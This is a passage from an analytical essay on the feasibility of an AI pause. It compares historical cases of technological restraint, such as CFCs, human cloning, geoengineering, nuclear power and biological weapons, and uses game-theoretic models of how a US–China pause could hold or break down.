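CFCs were useful. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States in 1987 had used them. Replacing them was expensive for society. In *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, a DuPont employee estimated the remaining costs at tens of billions of dollars.

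DuPont itself had much less to lose. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces its difficulties to 1975, when Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other companies followed, which left American producers with more factory capacity than they needed. Prices barely rose in real terms for over a decade. By the mid-1980s the two most common CFCs were only marginally profitable.

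DuPont expected the substitutes for CFCs to sell for five to ten times as much. Each one required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so only a few large firms could compete. If a substitute sold for five times the old price and customers bought half as much, revenue would be two and a half times as high. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But no customer would pay it while CFCs were still for sale, so DuPont needed governments to take them off the market.

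A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week the company decided to stop making CFCs. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the important decision came two years earlier, in 1986, when DuPont endorsed international limits with the commercial prospects firmly in mind.

The plan was still risky. The Los Angeles Times reported that one promising substitute for a CFC solvent turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. The electronics industry, which bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, then found ways to do without any such chemical. Congress also imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

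CFCs are therefore a counterexample to Monroe's claim as he worded it, at least if we aren't too strict about "very powerful". But they also support the suspicion behind it, because the leading producer expected to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They think the treaty needed the scientific evidence and the public alarm about the ozone hole as well as financial interest.

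### Who would have paid for human cloning?

The UN declaration on human cloning, which Manheim described as a worldwide ban, isn't binding, so the bans that matter are national ones. The declaration, quoted in McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*, calls on governments to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) calls this wording ambiguous. A government that sees no conflict between cloning research and human dignity can accept the declaration and still allow the research.

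The larger problem with the example is that few people wanted human cloning. If 10,000 people a year had paid as much for a cloned child as owners pay for a cloned pet, the business would have taken in $500 million a year, less than a fifth of the CFC market in 1988. The price for a child would probably be higher, but 10,000 customers is a generous guess. The case for military demand is also weak, because a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else.

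Cloning is good evidence against the claim that somebody will do anything scientists can do, but weak evidence against Monroe's claim, which was about technologies that quickly make their owners rich or powerful.

### Value to society and captured value

The CFC ban cost society far more than it cost DuPont. Economists would say that DuPont captured only a small part of its product's value. Captured value is the part of a technology's benefit that goes to whoever decides whether to build it.

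The idea can be written as a simple inequality. Let V be the total benefit of a technology, s the share that the builder keeps, and C everything that building it costs the builder, including fines and a damaged reputation. A builder who cares only about its own gain goes ahead when

s × V > C

If s is small enough, nobody will build the technology even if V is in the trillions. Leaving it alone then requires no restraint.

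Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts calls the uncertainty about who would have captured the value of the forgone technologies "the biggest reason for doubt" that the group's own case studies demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. The total value at stake in the three cases ran from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

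AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power in the United States would, each year, save $16 billion directly, avoid 20,000 deaths and bring $30 billion in climate benefits. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so the avoided deaths would be worth another $200 billion. Utilities and their customers could keep only the direct savings, about 6.5 percent of the total. The rest would go to people who breathe the air or live with the climate, whether or not they buy the electricity.

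### An earlier vaccine

Vaccine makers captured a far smaller share of the value. The earlier estimate was that challenge trials could have brought a COVID-19 vaccine one month sooner, and that the month was worth about $1 trillion to the world.

Pfizer sold about $37 billion worth of its vaccine in 2021. An extra month of sales at that rate would have brought in about $3 billion, or 0.3 percent of the trillion. Even this overstates the gain, because earlier approval would mostly have moved the same sales forward. Governments had ordered doses in advance, and the factories were making them as fast as they could. At an interest rate of 5 percent, receiving $37 billion a month early is worth about $150 million.

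Pfizer might also have saved some money on testing, though it would still have needed a large safety trial. But Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Pfizer was worth about $200 billion at the end of 2020, so even a 2 percent chance of ruin would have cost its shareholders $4 billion on average. That is more than the most generous estimate of the gain, so Pfizer had no financial reason to infect volunteers.

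Governments had more to gain than the companies did. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its share of the trillion dollars might have been around $250 billion, and its health agencies exist to create benefits of this kind. Yet no government had a challenge trial running before the first vaccines were approved. The companies' small share of the benefits can explain why they held back, but not why governments didn't push harder.

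### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering is a better test, because a single country could pay for it and keep a useful share of the benefit. AI Impacts estimated that it would benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

| Share of the benefit that one country keeps | Its gain if the total is $1 trillion a year | Its gain if the total is $10 trillion a year |
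|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 4% | $40 billion | $400 billion |

A country that kept 2 percent of the benefit would receive $20 billion to $200 billion a year. Its return would range from twice what it spent, with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, to 200 times as much, with the highest benefit and the lowest cost. To break even, it would need to keep 1 percent in the worst case and 0.01 percent in the best. Two percent is a modest assumption for a country like India, which produces between 3 and 4 percent of the world's output and is unusually exposed to heat.

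Heninger's own estimate for one large country is lower, a net gain of about $10 billion a year. That is much less tempting once a government considers that its neighbors would blame it for any failed monsoon. But it is still a gain, so low captured value can't fully explain why nobody has tried.

Korzekwa isn't surprised that no country has started, partly because a government loses little by waiting. The particles would work within months or years, and warming hasn't yet become very costly. But he points out that this doesn't explain the lack of research. Suppose a $20 million experiment raised the chance of a successful program by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the program were worth $20 billion a year to the country that ran it, the expected benefit from its first year alone would cover the cost of the experiment.

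The scientists who wanted to run such experiments would have received none of that $20 billion, and they risked their reputations. An oil company might have gained a great deal from a way to burn its product with less warming, but Korzekwa remarks that an oil executive who financed such an experiment would sound like a Bond villain. Such disapproval raises C, the cost to the builder in the inequality, and can stop a technology even when the builder would keep much of the value, which is the more hopeful lesson for anyone who wants an AI pause.

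The case is a limited precedent, however, because nobody had yet made money from geoengineering when the disapproval took hold, and no company had thousands of employees whose careers depended on it.

### What a pause would cost the AI industry

In another comment, Monroe argued that technologies such as genetic engineering and nuclear power have small payoffs in the distant future, which a small mistake can turn negative, but that AI already seemed to return more than 100 percent a year. He calculated that OpenAI had spent $68 million to train a model that was bringing in about $1 billion a month, and assumed that a tenth of the revenue was profit.

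Monroe's revenue figure was far too high, since OpenAI was taking in about $80 million a month in the summer of 2023. With Monroe's other assumptions, that would have meant a profit of $96 million a year, still a return of about 140 percent on the training cost. But the assumed profit margin was also wrong, because OpenAI was losing money once salaries, research and failed experiments were included. Monroe had shown that customers would pay a lot for AI, but not yet that anyone could make much profit from selling it.

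Investors now expect AI companies to capture a great deal of value. In 2023 Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that some actors expected to capture substantial value. In November 2026 Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. AI spending was also one reason the U.S. government revised its estimate of economic growth upward, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

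Share prices are forecasts of profits and can be wrong, but developers act on what they expect to earn. Nobody expected to earn nearly as much from cloning as developers now expect to earn from AI.

AI companies can also sell each model while they train the next, and better sales make it easier to raise money for a larger one. A country that wanted to cool the planet would have to pay for years before it saw most of the benefit.

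A pause would not take all of this away. Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) notes that nobody proposes to withdraw current systems. Companies could keep selling what they have and release new models they had shown to be low-risk. They would lose, or have to wait for, the profits they expect from more capable systems.

Delaying a technology sacrifices far less of its value than giving it up permanently. In an extreme case, Anthropic's entire $1.75 trillion valuation would come from systems it hasn't built yet, and a pause that binds every company would delay all of those profits equally. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a six-month pause would lower the company's value by about $80 billion and a one-year pause by about $160 billion, while a permanent ban would wipe out all of it. Anthropic's actual loss from a delay should be smaller because its existing products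 also earn money, though other companies would have losses too.

The objection that the forgone technologies were worth little is therefore strongest against a permanent ban on superintelligence, since no technology on the lists had an owner who stood to lose a trillion dollars. The objection is weaker against a six-month pause, which would cost one company a sum roughly within the range of what a country may be giving up each year by not cooling the planet.

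Besides shareholders, an AI pause would hurt the many AI employees who own stock, the chip makers and data center builders that have planned for years of growth, and the lenders that have financed some of the construction. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the CFC treaty was a poor model for climate policy. A handful of powerful companies stood to gain from the treaty and millions of customers shared the cost, whereas climate policy puts heavy costs on a few industries and spreads the benefits across everyone. An AI pause looks much more like climate policy in this respect.

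Some AI companies might still profit from a pause, as OPEC's members profit from pumping less. If everyone had to stop, the leaders could save the cost of the next training run and keep selling their current models. I doubt this would last, because competitors would catch up to the limit and prices would fall. If a rule allowed only models with proven safety, the first company to learn how to prove it might profit for longer. Like DuPont, it would have a product that sells only if the government removes the cheaper alternative. Chip makers have no obvious way to profit like this.

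### When the product would destroy its maker

All of these sums depend on the builder surviving to spend the money. If Grace is right that nobody has an incentive to build a machine that destroys its maker, they don't apply to a dangerous enough AI, because it has a negative value to whoever builds it, however much it might have earned.

How dangerous is dangerous enough? Let p be the probability that the system destroys its maker, G the maker's gain if it doesn't, and L the maker's loss if it does. Building is worthwhile, on average, when

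(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). If the loss is exactly as bad as the gain is good, the maker should stop at a risk of 50 percent. If it is 100 times as bad, the maker should stop at about 1 percent.

Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. A maker who applied the 10 percent figure to its own system would still build it if extinction were less than about nine times as bad as success would be good. At 5 percent, the threshold rises to 19 times. Most people would say that everyone's death, including their own, is much worse than that. But some people building AI, as Grace mentions, hope it will cure aging and let them live for a very long time. Someone who expects to die in a few decades anyway, and thinks only AI can prevent it, may rationally accept a large risk that the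 next generation would refuse.

The harder problem, as Grace concedes, is that the maker has to believe in the danger. The people in charge may be "very committed to being wrong", or they may expect the harm to arrive late and care more about a chance of scientific success now. She admits that few people are pessimistic enough for her comparison to fully hold. In the forum debate, Monroe said policymakers had no empirical evidence that advanced AI would be an existential risk, only experts' worries. Manheim answered that there was even less evidence that it was safe.

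Grace argues that people could hold back from dangerous AI out of self-interest, without a treaty or even much goodwill. She compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without any agreement because people know it is bad for them. If AI is as dangerous as she fears, good information could do much to persuade people not to build it, and convincing demonstrations of danger would help more than appeals to conscience.

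But people who stand to make money from a product are not neutral judges of its dangers. During the 1970s DuPont stressed the uncertainty of ozone science and asked the government to wait for more research. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it began to stress the risks of delay once it had committed to the substitutes, and in 1991 its executives urged the government to speed up the ban. Much stronger evidence accounts for some of the change, but the company's interests had also changed. An AI company still has an interest in stressing doubts about the dangers of its products.

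Some people in the industry, including Amodei and other signers of the employees' letter, have come to believe in the danger anyway. Amodei's company, with more than a trillion dollars at stake, is still building more capable systems, partly for fear that an authoritarian state might build them first.

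## Did restraint hold when a rival could gain by building?

A country that fears being overtaken may build a technology it considers dangerous, even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that if some developers agree to wait, others with fewer scruples may just go ahead. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out the theory behind this fear in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*.

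### Dafoe's theory

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. When Dafoe was a graduate student, most scholars in the field used the phrase only as an insult. They studied inventions in detail, found engineers and officials arguing over the options, and concluded that people's choices decided the outcome. Dafoe thinks this is true of single inventions over a few years, but that choices matter less over centuries.

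The reason is competition. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to get richer or stronger. The others then have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. An old saying holds that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Few groups have to lose a war to learn this, because governments imagine the war they might lose and arm themselves in advance.

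Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan, where the shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese weapons fell far behind, though Dafoe overstates the decline when he says the country lost the technology, since villagers kept guns to scare off wild boar. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and demanded trade. Within 15 years a new Japanese government had taken power and was rapidly copying Western industry. Japan could do without modern weapons only while stronger countries left it alone, and the sea had helped to keep them away.

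*Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad's statistical study of two centuries of technology adoption, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more competing states. Governments do this to avoid being attacked or coerced. But the finding is about the speed of adoption, and it doesn't rule out rivals agreeing to forgo a technology.

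If Dafoe is right, restraint should survive only where competition is weak, and the lists of forgone technologies should mostly contain such cases. His theory gives less reason to doubt that a short pause could hold. Competition took more than 200 years to reach Japan, and Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in modern times. A two-year halt would fail only if a rival could gain a decisive advantage within two years, as many people fear with AI.

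### The choice as a game

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build a powerful technology, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, neither gains or loses. If one builds alone, it gains 4 and the other loses 4. If both build, neither gets an advantage and each loses 2 through the expense and the added danger of war. A's result comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B builds |
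|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, +4 |
| A builds | +4, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 0, and if B builds, A loses 2 instead of 4. The same is true for B, so both build and each loses 2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the technology could also destroy both countries, whoever builds it, and that this danger amounts to an expected loss of 6 for each. Subtracting 6 from every result in which somebody builds gives a different game:

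| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| A builds | −2, −10 | −8, −8 |

A should now hold back if B does, since 0 is better than −2, but should still build if B builds. A's choice therefore depends on q, the probability it assigns to B holding back. A's average result is −10(1 − q) if it holds back and −2q − 8(1 − q) if it builds, so holding back is better when q is above 50 percent.

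For a shared loss of L, the same calculation gives

q > 2 / (L − 2)

With a loss of 10, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 25 percent likely to do the same. With a loss of 4 or less, holding back is not the better choice for A, even if it is certain B will hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a game of the second kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. States have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful is also the most likely to provoke a war or escape control. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. With that much trust, restraint is the better choice under the formula above once the shared loss exceeds 4.5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise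 argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

This argument works only if both governments believe in the danger. If B thinks the shared loss is only 2, it will expect to do better by building, whether or not A builds. Even if A is convinced that the loss is 6, it should build too if it knows B's view, because building leaves it at −8 and holding back leaves it at −10.

In the first game, a treaty without inspections restrains neither side, since each gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own. In the second game, a promise may be enough, because neither side wants to build alone and each needs only some assurance that the other won't build.

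Inspection can make a treaty work even in the first game. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret builder early enough for the other side to start building too. The secret builder then gets −2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 6d, which is below zero once d exceeds two thirds. A treaty can also impose penalties, such as trade sanctions. If these reduce a lone builder's payoff by more than 4, it loses by building alone.

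### How much rivalry was there in the listed cases?

| Case | Kind of rivalry | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Almost none | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Little | Britain ran one for COVID-19, and other countries could use the results |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Commercial | Farmers in North and South America grew them on a huge scale |
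| CFCs | Commercial | Other producers stopped too, under a treaty with trade penalties |
| Radiological weapons | Military | Both superpowers tested them, then gave them up |
| Biological weapons, United States | Military | The Soviet Union secretly built a much larger arsenal |
| Blinding lasers | Military | The United States and China both had products, then accepted a ban |
| Nuclear weapons, Argentina and Brazil | Military | Both stopped and began inspecting each other |

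Cloning and vaccine trials fit Dafoe's theory easily. A country that bans cloning loses nothing if its neighbor allows it, and a country that won't infect volunteers can read the results from one that does. Countries competed somewhat for prestige over COVID-19 vaccines, and Russia approved one in August 2020 before large trials had finished. But neither cloning nor vaccine trials show much about what governments do when a rival's success would hurt them.

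Commercial rivalry put pressure on Europe over modified crops. Europe lost the trade case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, but its farmers still hardly grow the crops. Europe is rich enough to bear the cost, which it reduced by importing modified feed. Competition has since had some effect, as supporters of the 2025 deal on gene-edited crops argued in part that European plant breeders were falling behind.

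With CFCs, governments changed the incentives. American chemical companies had worried that Washington would restrict them alone and leave the market to foreign competitors, which is one reason they came to favor an international agreement. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions then made it costly for countries to stay out. Cheating can also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Detection took years, but that was soon enough because the ozone layer changes slowly.

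The military cases are the best test of this question, and countries dropped several of these technologies despite having a capable rival. Radiological weapons are the weakest example because they gave a lone builder almost no advantage over an enemy with nuclear bombs. Restraint in blinding lasers could last without inspectors because the protocol bans their use, which would leave blinded soldiers as evidence, but allows countries to keep developing them. An army attacked with them could therefore respond fairly quickly, so neither side risked much by trusting the other.

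Argentina and Brazil are the best evidence that restraint can hold under strong competition. They were military rivals and nuclear weapons are extremely powerful, yet neither built one. Each could inspect the other's nuclear facilities. But Monteiro and Debs question whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb, and the rivalry was already easing. India and Pakistan, which were far more hostile to each other and had no such inspections, both built nuclear weapons.

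### What the Soviet germ program shows about inspection

The American decision to give up biological weapons survived a rival's cheating because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons, so it lost little by being the only one to hold back. A country that thought biological weapons were decisive could hardly have kept to the same policy.

Without inspectors, the Soviet Union could cheat for nearly two decades. Ken Alibek and his colleagues at Biopreparat believed the Americans were cheating too, and the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise. Building is the better choice in both versions of the game for anyone who believes their rival is cheating. The Soviet leaders might have built anyway if they had known the Americans were honest, but they never faced that choice.

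That opportunity came very late, in December 1991, when Alibek, a senior weapons scientist, joined a Soviet delegation that visited several former American germ weapons sites. The few days of visits convinced him that the American program had ended, after two decades of official statements had failed to. He left for the United States the following year.

Governments never added regular inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced them, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories. The objection had some merit, because a germ laboratory can use the same equipment for legal and illegal work. The same objection would apply at least as strongly to AI companies, which would have to risk exposing extremely valuable secrets to foreign inspectors.

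### The United States and China

How much the Soviet example matters depends partly on whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, so far, only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race. It warns that the United States could lose such a race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or lose control of the system it builds. Chinese companies are more open about superintelligence than their government is, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive set out a plan for reaching it. If Beijing is not racing, American officials have more reason to expect it to hold back, although that could change if the United States races openly.

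*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, contains the most detailed model of how a pause between rivals could fail. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The paper uses these generic roles to test the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040.

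In the model, a leader that pauses alone keeps its lead for about 12 months, even though the follower starts only six months behind. The follower slows down because about four fifths of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy.

Gan then considers a joint pause that one country could secretly break. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 in an open race. A cheater gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and a country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. By the same method as in the simpler game, inspectors must have at least a (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or 32 percent, chance of catching a cheater in time. This is lower than two thirds because a cheater here gains less relative to what it loses if caught.

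"In time" means before the follower overtakes the frozen leader. The time this takes gets shorter during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. A secret program that starts on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Each country therefore has less time to react, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

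Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the costs assumed in the paper, they can afford enough monitoring only while the deadline is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause, the deadline is shorter than that.

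| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both do equal safety research, which inspectors verify | 25.5 |
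| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control after a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |

As Gan says, the dates are illustrations, because no data support the payoffs or monitoring costs. The direction of the effects is more informative. Close rivals find a pause harder to sustain because neither has much time to respond if the other breaks it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports a similar warning based on an earlier model of technology races. China's progress could therefore make a pause harder to sustain even if it persuades Washington to negotiate, although the two sides may also need to be roughly equal for both to see a pause as fair.

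The last row of the table shows why fairness matters. If the leader expects to win most of a race and an agreement is based on the same unequal shares, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more to gain by cheating. The Baruch Plan of 1946 ran into a related problem. The United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, but it already had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. Chinese officials could likewise see an AI pause that freezes an American lead as an attempt to make that lead permanent.

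The model is also very sensitive to how dangerous AI is. In the baseline, a country that builds alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance were above 34 percent and the other figures stayed the same, the value of cheating would fall below 2.5. Neither country would then want to build alone, and the game would become the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*.

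But greater danger can also undermine the threat that holds an agreement together. Gan tests a more dangerous scenario, drawing on estimates from the AI Futures Project, in which a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival knows this, so the risk of getting caught doesn't deter it. In the model, the threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

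Two omissions probably matter more than the exact dates. Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, a concern that helped defeat germ weapons inspections. Gan also assumes that computing power will keep growing. An agreement that also stopped this growth would keep the deadline from getting shorter.

### Could one country show restraint alone?

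*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a different kind of restraint. It assumes that the United States builds very powerful AI and examines how the country could convince others that it wouldn't use the AI to destroy or subjugate them. A government that expected such an attack might strike first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The paper leaves out the option of not building the technology, but much of its analysis of why promises fail also applies to a one-sided pause.

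The first difficulty is that a promise made today has to bind a country that may become much stronger. A government that breaks an ordinary promise loses some trust among voters and allies. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show that the penalty for breaking this one would have to be at least as large as the gain from dominating everyone else. A country that dominant would also have less reason to care what its allies thought.

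Large sacrifices don't solve this problem. A peaceful government would make them to reassure its rivals, but so would an aggressive one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. This may be part of why Nixon's renunciation failed to convince Soviet scientists. A country hiding a better germ weapons program could also have destroyed its old stocks without losing much.

Governments also change. Rivals might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what the current one would want after gaining so much power.

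Patell and Guest think penalties that take effect automatically could work better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked. A more ambitious option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no other system in a secret data center. They would need the same assurance to trust an American pause.

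The paper is more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals doubt that AI could bring total dominance or that the United States would abuse it. Limited reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. It might not persuade a rival to stop building, because a government can believe that the United States means no harm and still want the technology for itself.

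## How long did restraint last, and what happened when it ended?

In Gan's model, a pause between two rivals breaks down after about a year and a half. Historical cases of restraint have lasted from seven months to two and a half centuries. In the table below, "pause" means the people holding back expected to start again, "permanent" means they set no end date, and "slowdown" means the technology stayed legal but became rarer or more expensive.

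| Case | Dates | Length | Kind | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gene-splicing experiments | 1974–75 | 7 months | Pause | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| American, Soviet and British nuclear tests | 1958–61 | Almost 3 years | Pause | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| EU approvals of new modified crops | 1998–2004 | About 6 years | Pause | New labeling rules and a trade complaint |
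| North Korean plutonium production | 1994–2002 | 8 years | Pause | The deal with the United States collapsed |
| Alcohol in the United States | 1920–33 | 13 years | Permanent | Voters turned against Prohibition |
| Geoengineering research | 1970s–2006 | About 30 years | Slowdown | Paul Crutzen's essay |
| New American power reactors | 1978–2013 | 35 years | Slowdown | Federal loan guarantees and tax credits |
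| Supersonic flight over American land | 1973–2025 | 52 years | Permanent | A presidential order to repeal the ban |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | 1600s–1850s | About 250 years | Slowdown | American warships |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos, United States | Since 2015 | 11 years | Renewed yearly | Still in force |
| Blinding lasers | Since 1995 | 31 years | Permanent | Still in force |
| CFC production in rich countries | Since 1996 | 30 years | Permanent | Still in force |
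| Human cloning | Since 1997 | 29 years | Permanent in many countries | Still in force |
| Italian nuclear power | Since 1990 | 36 years | Permanent | Still in force, but the government wants to end it |
| American biological weapons | Since 1969 | 57 years | Permanent | Still in force |

None of the four pauses lasted longer than eight years. The gene-splicing and crop pauses ended after scientists or governments had written new rules. The two nuclear pauses ended when one side resumed its nuclear work. None of the four was planned to last a fixed period of several years and then ended on schedule, so the five-year pause in Plan A would be new.

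Restraint that lasted for decades usually had no end date. But a temporary ban can also last a long time if its supporters keep the votes to renew it. The American ban on pregnancies with edited embryos, for example, has lasted through yearly renewals.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts writes that most of the evidence for global pauses covers about 50 years. This is partly because several of the best-known cases began around 1970 and can't have lasted much longer than 50 years yet. Some may eventually last a century, though others may end next year.

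### Decades without new American reactors

In "Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia", Heninger responds to people who think a long halt to AI would require a dictatorship or leave humanity worse off. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would have no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. In his account, regulators instead made reactors too expensive to build, while other industries kept growing. He thinks AI development could stall in the same way.

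The dates exaggerate the gap, as AI Impacts admits in a footnote. They run from the start of construction at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina to the completion of Vogtle's third reactor. The gap between construction starts was 35 years, and utilities finished dozens of older projects in the meantime. Regulation was only one of the reasons orders stopped.

The view Heninger disputes is common. Sam Altman wrote in 2022 that people must either make AGI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny.

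The argument came up again at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, when Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

Heninger thinks national rules can do more than this suggests, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters need capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, and if regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't re-form abroad. His evidence is that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. He adds that copying is much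 harder to prevent than invention, since the copier already knows the design works.

The Chinese reactor also illustrates the risk of stopping alone. The United States abandoned the design, nobody improved on it much for half a century, and then China resumed work on it. A pause in one country might therefore delay a technology for a long time and still let another country take the lead.

Limits on nuclear power were also easy to enforce, because nobody can build a power plant in secret and few American utilities wanted to build one at all. One reader commented that Heninger had left out the bans that failed, which tended to involve things people could make cheaply and out of sight. Prohibition fits that description, since Americans kept making and smuggling alcohol throughout.

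Another reader thought the historical comparison would soon be out of date, because cheap networks of police drones could let governments enforce bans they couldn't enforce before. If so, a lasting ban on AI would be more feasible than history suggests, but fear of a police state would also be more reasonable.

A third objection was that AI pays off much faster than nuclear power, because a developer can train and release a system within a year. Heninger answered that governments expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to economic growth, no more than some technologies they had turned down would have added. He also noted that a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. His answer was fair in 2023, but it is much less convincing now that investment in AI is large enough to affect national growth figures.

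Matthew Barnett's position is closer to Heninger's than it first appears. Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, thought in 2023 that there was a considerable chance society would in practice ban AI indefinitely. According to AI Impacts, he accepted that ordinary regulation, growing stricter over time, might hold AI back for 50 years, but thought a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic, probably a worldwide police state. He would prefer even that to an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence for one was strong enough.

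Heninger doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either. Any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it going, and a police state whose own elite no longer believes in it will fall apart. The disagreement hardly matters for current proposals, none of which would have to last 1,000 years. Barnett's 50-year figure also fits poorly with the Mechanize essay's claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, because if AI came 50 years late, many other inventions would arrive before it.

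One reader objected to the length of a 50-year pause because most of the people he loved would die of old age before it ended. His objection concerns whether a long pause is worth having, and it is weaker against a pause of a year or two.

### The search for overhang

A short pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips might keep improving during the pause, and developers could then train much larger systems as soon as it ended. Researchers call such a buildup of unused inputs an overhang. A jump would leave society no time to get used to intermediate systems and give safety researchers less time to study them.

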